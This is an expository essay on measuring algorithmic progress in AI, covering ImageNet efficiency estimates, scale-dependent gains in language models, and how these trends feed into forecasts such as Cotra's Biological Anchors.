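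Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain, settle this by averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, algorithms get (8 + 14)/2 = 11 points and compute gets (12 + 6)/2 = 9, which add up to the full 20. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu also split the algorithms' share into compute-augmenting progress, which has the same effect as more compute, and data-augmenting progress, which has the same effect as more training data. The table gives the shares, in per cent, for some of their pairs. ResNeXt-101 is a later relative of ResNet, BiT-L is a very large ResNet, and ViT-e is a very large transformer.

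| From → to | Compute-augmenting algorithms | Data-augmenting algorithms | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 60 | 5 | 35 | no change |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 65 | 6 | 29 | no change |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 36 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-e | 28 | 6 | 41 | 25 |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 21 | 4 | 50 | 25 |

In total, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement, depending on the pair. Their share is largest in the early years, when networks improved a great deal using the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. It is smaller for the very large later networks, which used far more compute and data. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Scale accounts for a larger share in language models, where Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only 5–40%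 of the improvement to algorithms.

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute had stopped growing, some of the algorithms' share might therefore have disappeared too, so we can't use these shares to work out what would have happened without that growth.

In every pair, most of the algorithmic progress was compute-augmenting. The yearly rates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. By the central estimate, a given amount of data became worth about 1.5 times as much each year, compared with 2.7 times for compute. But the interval for data ranges from a substantial decline to a nearly fourfold gain, so the sample isn't enough to establish that data-augmenting progress happened at all.

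Hernandez and Brown describe a network that needs fewer passes (epochs) through the same pictures as more data-efficient. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, such a network saves compute rather than data, because its training set is the same size. GoogLeNet's 11-fold saving in epochs would therefore count as compute-augmenting progress.

### How far the target moves the rate

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated halving times for five levels of top-1 accuracy to show the weakness of the fixed-target method. The last column gives the equivalent yearly reductions.

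| Target, top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000-fold |

The halving time varies more than tenfold between the easiest and hardest targets. Much as in the invented example, nearly all of the variation comes near the top, between 84% and 88% accuracy. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes only by a factor of 1.4. The 88% target was about as high as the best networks of the time could reach (leading ones without extra training data got to around 87%), so any older method would have needed a huge amount of compute to match it.

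This is partly because the formula multiplies the data factor by the compute factor. Suppose that in one year better algorithms raise the data factor from 0.90 to 0.91. With a target of 60%, the required compute factor falls from 0.667 to 0.659, which reduces the compute needed by about a fifth. With a target of 88%, a similarly small fall, from 0.978 to 0.967, reduces it 14-fold, because each further gain in accuracy takes far more compute near the ceiling. Both reductions come on top of the 2.8-fold gain from compute-augmenting progress.

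Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Yet even at 60% accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu's table gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. An easy target may well make progress look slower, but most of this gap must come from other differences between the two studies.

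They also mention better software libraries, but these could affect the estimate only for networks whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from GPU time, usually by assuming 30% utilisation. If a later network ran at 40%, they would underestimate its operations, and the better utilisation would look like a better algorithm. The difference between nine and 16 months may also be partly due to chance, because the interval is wide.

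### What could bias the estimate

The data cover only a hundred-odd networks, mostly from the later years, which is few for a formula with this many coefficients. Several quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of the random samples, the best fit was a different set from the usual one, which made the estimated uncertainty much larger. The shortage of early networks also led Erdil and Besiroglu to assume a constant rate of progress. Their nine-month figure is therefore an average over the decade and can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

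The result also depends on priors, which are assumptions about plausible coefficient values that go into the fit along with the data. Their influence would be negligible with a large dataset, but with a small one, different priors would change the halving time.

Leaving out networks designed by architecture search probably makes progress look a little slower than it was. Hernandez and Brown's series gives an idea of how much, because its last record holder, EfficientNet-b0, came from such a search. Without it, the best gain by May 2019 would be ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold instead of 44-fold, and the doubling time would be 18 months instead of 15. One reason to exclude these networks is that the compute reported for the final training run doesn't include the search. The effect is small compared with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

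A more serious problem is that the formula uses the date in place of a direct measure of algorithms. It treats all networks from the same month as having equally good methods, although some research groups are clearly ahead of others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. If the groups with the best methods also train at the largest scale, some of the benefit of their methods is attributed to scale, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods instead let groups train at a smaller scale, the estimate is too high.

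Whitfill was writing about *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which applied a similar approach to text and found a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. He simulated algorithms improving by 45% a year, using that study's dates and dataset sizes. The fitted rate was 16.5% when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% with the opposite correlation. These numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed the groups differ, but the argument applies to almost any estimate from published models, including Erdil and Besiroglu's.

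Whitfill also found a hint that the language-model study overstated progress. Controlled experiments, which change the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the study's fit to published models gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean that the study overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways. Anson Ho, the study's first author, describes it as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Nobody has run the same check for image recognition, so the direction of any error in the nine-month figure is unknown.

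Hernandez and Brown largely avoid this problem because they trained nearly all the networks themselves. Their 44-fold gain is therefore a better measurement, but it covers progress towards only one accuracy target.

### The same problem in language models

Recent estimates for language models vary even more with the target score. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Scher chose 12 scores on a combined index and measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each one fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The yearly reduction ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold.

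Much of that spread comes from having few data points rather than from the difficulty of the targets. The twofold figure rests on two models released five weeks apart. The 30,000-fold figure is for a score that Grok 3 was the first in the dataset to reach. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 was trained with an unusually large amount of compute, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. Without Grok 3, the estimate is still about 3,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example: GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. As a yearly rate, that is 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

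Price declines show a similar spread. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reports that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. These figures also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins, so they don't measure algorithmic progress alone.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead combines 38 tests into a single scale of capability. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Because the tests range from easy ones that separate weak models to hard ones that separate strong models, the scale can still compare models after any one test becomes too easy.

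Converting capability into efficiency also requires assuming that each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount at every level. A new algorithm then saves the same fraction of compute whatever the target, so the assumption itself removes any dependence on the target. Scher notes that the estimate of how much capability each tenfold increase adds relies on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. When Ho and his co-authors instead compared models at fixed levels of capability, the yearly reductions in compute again ranged widely, from twofold to 400-fold.

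## Whether efficiency gains hold at every scale

The 44-fold gain on ImageNet comes from training runs no larger than AlexNet's, which took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A typical notable AI model of 2023 took around 10²² FLOP. Applying the ImageNet figure to a model of that size means assuming that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Some improvements do, but others save a larger fraction as the training run grows, and some help only above a certain size.

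### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an older method's compute would have to grow to match a newer method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues write the gain as a function, f(C). If the older method reaches a given level of performance with compute C, the newer method reaches it with C / f(C). For example, if f(10¹⁸) is 5, the newer method needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the older one at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

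The shape of f depends on how fast each method improves with compute. Suppose that the error, measured above some unavoidable minimum, follows a power law for both methods:

old method: error = a / C^α

new method: error = b / C^β

To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs an amount C′ for which b / C′^β = a / C^α. Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β), and therefore

f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

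If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. On logarithmic axes, the two methods' lines are parallel. If β is larger, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with scale.

Even a small difference between the exponents matters over a large range of compute. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain grows as C^(1/6), so a million-fold rise in compute makes it ten times larger. A method that reduced compute by a factor of 3 in a small experiment would, without any change to the method, reduce it by a factor of 30 in a run a million times as large.

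In these formulas, C is the old method's compute. Historical studies usually start from the newer model's compute, C′, instead, and the gain then grows as C′^(β/α − 1). In the example the exponent is 0.2, so a million-fold rise in C′ makes the gain about 16 times larger.

The gain can also be less than 1 at some scales, so the new method is worse there. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) mentions a study which found that data filtering (removing poor examples from the training set) helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

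An efficiency gain that grows with compute also looks larger at higher accuracy targets, because higher accuracy usually takes more compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports faster rates of progress at high accuracy, but they aren't evidence that gains depend on scale, because the formula behind them assumes that a better algorithm has the same multiplier on compute at every scale.

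### Small and large image networks

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits, using 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and tried to improve it with newer techniques. His faithful copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. Using a modern error measure and method of adjusting the parameters cut this to 72, and randomly shifting the training images by up to one pixel cut it to 43. He then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Together with a simpler function at the end of each neuron's calculation, this reduced the errors to 32. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites the overall 60% reduction in errors as a sign of how much training techniques have contributed to computer vision.

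The network stayed the same size, so reading a digit took no more arithmetic than before. Training took more, because the improved version made 80 passes through the pictures instead of 23. But extra passes alone hardly helped the 1989 version. It would probably never have reached 32 mistakes however long it trained, so the compute-equivalent gain for this target has no finite value.

Other inventions did not help at this size. Karpathy built a tiny vision transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, and it performed worse than the convolutional one. He expected residual connections and batch normalisation to matter only in much larger networks. A researcher who had thought of the vision transformer in 1989 would have tested it, found that it performed worse, and abandoned it.

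The same design, the vision transformer, beat ResNets when Google trained it on hundreds of millions of pictures. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs on three training sets. With ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformers scored a few percentage points lower than ResNets of similar size, and the large transformer did worse than the smaller one. With 14 million pictures, the two transformers scored about the same. The large one showed its full advantage only with 303 million. The likely reason is that convolution, which ResNets use, builds in the facts that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from examples, which lowers its accuracy mainly when examples are few.

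With the largest training set, the smaller of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' two main transformers reached 87.76% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips. The best comparable ResNet reached 87.54% after 9,900 core-days. The two also differed in training schedule and other settings, so architecture may not explain all of this 15-fold difference in compute. In their controlled comparison, transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for equal performance. Hybrids, which put a transformer on top of a convolutional network, did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference disappeared at larger ones.

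If transformers had a steeper scaling curve than convolutional networks, their lead should have kept growing. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021. They trained it on about 4 billion labelled images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They estimated the transformers' compute for the same type of chip.

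| Network | Type | Top-1 accuracy | Pre-training, TPU-v4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

At this scale the two designs are practically equal. The convolutional network's small lead in compute probably means nothing, because its designers had optimised it for this chip and it performs worse on others. Smith and colleagues also point out that many papers had compared transformers with the original ResNet from 2015, a weak baseline. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported a similar result at a smaller scale. ConvNeXt, pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet, was at least as accurate as transformers of similar size and slightly faster.

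In image recognition, the transformer's efficiency gain over convolution rises from below 1 to about 1 or somewhat more as the training set grows, with little sign of a further rise. Part of the early two- to fourfold advantage came from using ResNet as the baseline. The 44-fold gain at AlexNet's accuracy came from other improvements, and nobody seems to have measured how the gains from those vary over a wide range of compute. Researchers have made such measurements only for language models.

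### Taking the progress of language models apart

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues estimated the eight-month halving time from more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues put the resulting total gain at 22,000-fold, which is about 14 halvings, or not quite ten years at this rate. A full 11 years would give over 90,000-fold. The total is also very uncertain, because the original 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a ten-year gain of anywhere from about 400-fold to 17 million-fold.

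Ho and colleagues' main formula multiplies the value of every parameter and every piece of training data by the same factor each year, whatever the size of the model. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time, and these predicted the data almost as well, accounting for 88% to 91% of the variation compared with 91% for the main formula. We therefore can't tell from published models whether the scaling curves of newer methods are parallel to those of older methods or steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* studied more recent models but couldn't settle the question either, because the older ones among them covered too narrow a range of compute.

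Whitfill objects that the formula ignores differences between research groups. His first-pass correction divides the growth rate by nine. Because the rate is in an exponent, this would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to the ninth root of 22,000, or about 3-fold. Progress would fall from 2.8-fold a year to 12% a year. The factor of nine comes from a low data exponent, which Ho and colleagues attributed to the size of the models in their sample.

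Experiments can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text). The best modern arrangement of normalisation, which keeps values at a steady size between layers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 compared with the older arrangement. The optimiser AdamW, which adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. A newer way of marking word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

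These gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to make a "Retro Transformer", close to the 2017 design. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They also compared the modern version with an LSTM, the type of network most language models used before transformers, which reads text in order and carries a memory along. Here the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts suit a different engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

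Three other improvements were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from the literature. Mixture of experts, which uses only a few parts of the network for each piece of text, might improve efficiency 2-fold, better training data 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into pieces 1.6-fold. Multiplying these estimates by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

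The 7.9-fold gain alone is more than twice the 3-fold total that Whitfill's correction implies, and it comes from controlled experiments that the research groups' habits don't affect. The factor of nine is therefore probably too large, though a smaller bias in the same direction is still possible.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing progress by training LSTMs and transformers with from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The loss above its estimated minimum fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, so the changes since 2017 hardly affected the exponent. Switching the optimiser didn't affect it much either.

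The gain of 7.9 applies to a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At a lower loss, which takes a transformer about 27 times as much compute, the measured gain was 29. The exponents imply that the gain grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), so 27 times as much compute should multiply it by 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28.

The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of it on size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a network about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute, and used this recipe to train a model called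 Chinchilla. The two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested and differ more above them. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The savings grow because the old recipe moves further from the ideal curve, whose slope stays the same.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute that the trend among notable models gives for 2023. The largest models of that year used far more. Like Gundlach and colleagues' own total, the table leaves out training data and text splitting because the estimates for these are so uncertain.

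| Change | Gain near 10¹⁵ FLOP | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 5.9 | 352 |
| New division between size and data | not included | 3.7 |
| Later changes to the transformer, with mixture of experts | about 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | about 16 | about 3,360 |

The two changes that depend on scale account for a factor of about 1,300, and everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which gives the two changes 88% of the total. The combined gain of about 3,400 still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. That gap could come from better data, from many small improvements that nobody tested, or from errors in the exponents.

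On this account, progress for small models was slower than progress in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas the price of computing falls 32-fold in a decade if it halves every two years. Groups with large budgets have gained far more from the same published ideas than groups with small budgets.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the method chosen for comparison. Suppose a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers were trained with compute growing at the pace of notable models. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. Relative to ordinary transformers, it wouldn't grow at all, because they would stay twice as efficient. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so the 63% comes entirely from using more compute on a method that improves faster with compute than LSTMs do.

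### How far to trust the extrapolation

Even the largest transformer in the experiments took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 65,000 in compute. Over that range, a slight change in the exponents has a large effect. If the gap between them were 25% smaller or larger, a difference of less than 0.01, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, even with the curves fixed at the measured values for 10¹⁶ FLOP. The scale-dependent changes would still make up most of the total.

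The first version of the paper estimated a 21,400-fold gain, according to Forethought. Its close match with Ho and colleagues' figure was partly a coincidence, because that version extended the curves to 2025 compute levels, as MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* states, while Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023.

The comparison is also weak because the LSTM may have been tuned less well than the transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could give the LSTM a steeper curve. In image recognition, the transformer's advantage shrank once someone trained a good convolutional network with a comparable budget. On the other hand, the exponent for transformers matches earlier work that split text the same way, and a study of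 speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs. Other studies, however, had found that changing the architecture or the optimiser makes little difference to the exponent.

The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰, so the two estimates differ widely.

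In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence probably explains a good part of the measured progress. But he objects to extrapolating so far, and adds that the dependence on scale might change with scale. A curve that is steeper between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP may not stay steeper up to 10²². Ho also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which the experiments held fixed.

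There is good evidence that the transformer gained on the LSTM within the tested range. It plausibly kept gaining at the same rate up to 2023 compute budgets, but the factor of 352 is little more than an illustration.

### Whether researchers aimed for scale

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest that this reflects what researchers were looking for rather than something about algorithms in general. Compute budgets were growing quickly, so a method that helped next year's larger run was worth more than one that helped this year's smaller run. Researchers had no reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and could not have tested them. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors economise on what is scarce and make the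 most of what is becoming plentiful. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that get more out of a fixed budget, as university groups already do to some extent.

One figure in the same paper supports this. The time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 1.33-fold gain from changes to the transformer since 2017. Things their comparison left out, possibly better data and better use of the chips, must explain some of the gap, but a factor of 500 is a lot to explain this way. The 44-fold gain on ImageNet was also at a modest, fixed target. But on CIFAR-10, training time fell only about threefold in five years.

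Ho doubts that methods with large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the largest and best-funded groups weren't looking. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because students, universities and makers of phone software have always had to work with little compute and so had good reason to look.

### If compute stopped growing

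If the largest training run stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP from now on and efficiency gains were the same at every scale, algorithmic progress would continue as before. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a run of that size would match today's equivalent of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 8 × 10²⁴ after two.

If gains depend on scale as Gundlach and colleagues describe, progress slows, because the methods already in use stop increasing their advantage over older ones and only new inventions help. Forethought calculates from the first version of the paper that, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain would have been 155-fold, or about 7 doublings instead of 14. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a period without an equally important invention would bring much less. Good ideas would also be harder to recognise, because a method that only helps at 10²⁶ FLOP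 looks useless, or even harmful, to someone who can't train above 10²⁴.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving the algorithms tenfold, to A = 1,000, changes nothing. Raising compute tenfold instead, to T = 100, gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. In such a world, even AI systems that did all the research themselves would soon run out of progress to make on a fixed set of chips.

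If the bias towards scale came from researchers' choices, a halt in compute growth would slow progress at first, but progress would then recover as researchers turned to methods for fixed budgets. No one knows how complete the recovery would be. Forethought adds that the level of compute at which growth stops may matter, because each level may make a new set of methods worth using. A halt at 10³² FLOP could therefore leave researchers with much more to discover than a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP.

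Whether efficiency gains hold at every scale matters for policy because some proposals would cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because its designers expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year, which would soon make the cap ineffective. If most of that fall depended on growing compute, the cap would last longer without limits on research, and the case for those limits would be weaker. If researchers can instead redirect their efforts to improvements that work at smaller scales, a cap would encourage them to find the improvements that make it ineffective.

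The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, with no long halt that could test these predictions. The closest thing to a test is the year before February 2026, when, according to Ho, AI capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

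## From an efficiency trend to a forecast

Forecasters usually multiply physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2012, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, because 2012 methods would have needed that much to do equally well.

Hernandez and Brown estimated how much effective compute grew in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI had found that the physical compute of such runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. By 2018, ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy, so:

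300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Most of this growth came from using more chips. Hernandez and Brown divide the 300,000-fold increase into cheaper hardware, which they assume followed Moore's law, and greater spending on chips running in parallel. Moore's law gives a factor of 8 over six years, which leaves a factor of 37,500 for the extra chips. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for two-thirds of the 7.5-million-fold growth, better algorithms for a fifth and cheaper hardware for about an eighth.

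To explain what the product means, Hernandez and Brown imagine a team that scales up the methods of 2012 until they match the best systems of 2018. The team can add compute, parameters and data and adjust some settings, but can't use newer ideas. A 25-fold gain means this team would need 25 times as much compute as the real systems of 2018. Nobody has tried this. The figure of 25 comes from image classifiers trained with less compute than AlexNet, while AlphaGo Zero played Go and used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, though they think 25 is probably too low.

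### Four premises

The argument from efficiency trends to fast AI progress has four premises:

1. The compute needed for an existing capability keeps falling.
2. The compute needed for a new capability falls at the same rate.
3. Efficiency gains and growth in physical compute multiply.
4. Both trends continue.

The growth in physical compute and the growth in efficiency together imply that effective compute grows much faster than physical compute. For example, if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grows at the ImageNet rate of 1.68-fold, effective compute grows about sixfold. Hernandez and Brown decline to say whether the trends will continue, so the full argument comes from the forecasters who used their result.

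Researchers can measure efficiency only on tasks with clear scores, and these may be the tasks that improve fastest. Katja Grace gave this warning in a 2013 survey of algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems. According to Hernandez and Brown's summary of the survey, she estimated that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, but advised readers to treat this estimate as optimistic.

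The best evidence that such a trend can last comes from mixed-integer programming, which looks for the best solution to a planning problem when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on each route. On 1,892 real problems, commercial software doubled in speed about every 13 months on fixed hardware. Over 20 years it became about 500,000 times as fast, while Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500. The head of a company that sells this software ran the test and had an incentive to show progress, but he stopped each search after 30,000 seconds, which made the older, slower programs look better than they were. This record makes two decades of steady gains plausible for a problem with strong commercial demand, but it doesn't show that the ImageNet trend continued after 2019.

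**The same rate for new capabilities.** In her 2020 forecast of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra doubted that the compute needed for new capabilities would fall as fast as it had for image recognition (quoted in Alexander 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). Many research groups could work directly on an ImageNet score, but nobody can directly optimise a capability that doesn't exist yet, so improvements have to carry over from other tasks. A very general system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, so halving the compute it needs could take longer.

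Hernandez and Brown argue that the trend may instead understate progress, because it can leave out the largest gains, those that first make a capability possible. For example, twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so checking every order would be impractical, but a good sorting method needs fewer than 100 comparisons. A study that began with the first practical sorting program would miss this gain and record only later refinements. The ImageNet series starts with AlexNet, so it has the same gap. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might represent gains of 100-fold or more.

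But these hidden gains don't help much in predicting dates, because nobody knows how large the gain for a future capability will be or how long researchers will take to find it.

Multiplying a training run's compute by the efficiency gain is correct by definition if the gain applies at that run's scale. But gains can depend on scale, and measuring one at today's scale would mean training a model with an old method, using far more compute than anyone can afford.

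Forecasters can also count the same improvement twice, as Byrnes (2026) explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, but they have trouble communicating and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60% and record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. An outsider sees only more chips running at 60%, and so has already counted the engineers' work as growth in physical compute. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by counting only the operations each network needed.

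Physical compute could not keep growing at its old rate for long. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost several million dollars and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute grew tenfold a year while its price halved every two years, spending on the largest runs would have to grow about sevenfold a year. Starting from $5 million, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over six years. Compute growth did slow, to about 3.6-fold a year according to the figures for 2020 to 2025 that Alexander uses.

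Efficiency gains also need growing investment. Hernandez and Brown cite an economic study that found keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also think the growth in private investment in AI start-ups, from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, was probably important for the efficiency trend. But a slower trend can still produce large changes, since a 3.6-fold increase each year compounds to about 600-fold in five years. AI systems may also take over enough of the research to offset the rising need for researchers.

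### The Biological Anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute required from several comparisons, most of them with biology. One used the computing capacity of the human brain, and another used all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra then projected growth in spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when effective compute would reach the required level. Her median date was around 2050.

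She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the AlexNet result, with its halving time of 16 months. She also used a second-hand summary of Grace's survey, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress than these figures because of her doubts about new capabilities, but noted that some readers would prefer to assume faster progress.

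Alexander compares the forecast with a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which used later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, whereas the later estimate was 200%, or threefold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (Physical compute also happened to grow 3.6-fold a year, and multiplying this by the threefold efficiency gain gives the 10.7, allowing for rounding.)

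We can work out how much of this error came from the ImageNet trend by correcting one assumption at a time, as in the table. A 16-month doubling time means growth of 68% a year, so Cotra's adjustment reduced the yearly factor from 1.68 to 1.3. Dividing her 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute by 1.3 gives an assumed growth in physical compute of about 2.8-fold a year. The table's last column shows how long a trillion-fold increase would take at a constant rate, since Alexander describes the forecast as covering about twelve orders of magnitude.

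| Assumptions | Efficiency, per year | Physical compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a trillion-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| ImageNet rate without the adjustment | 1.68-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Later estimate of efficiency | 3.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Later estimates of both | 3.0-fold | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

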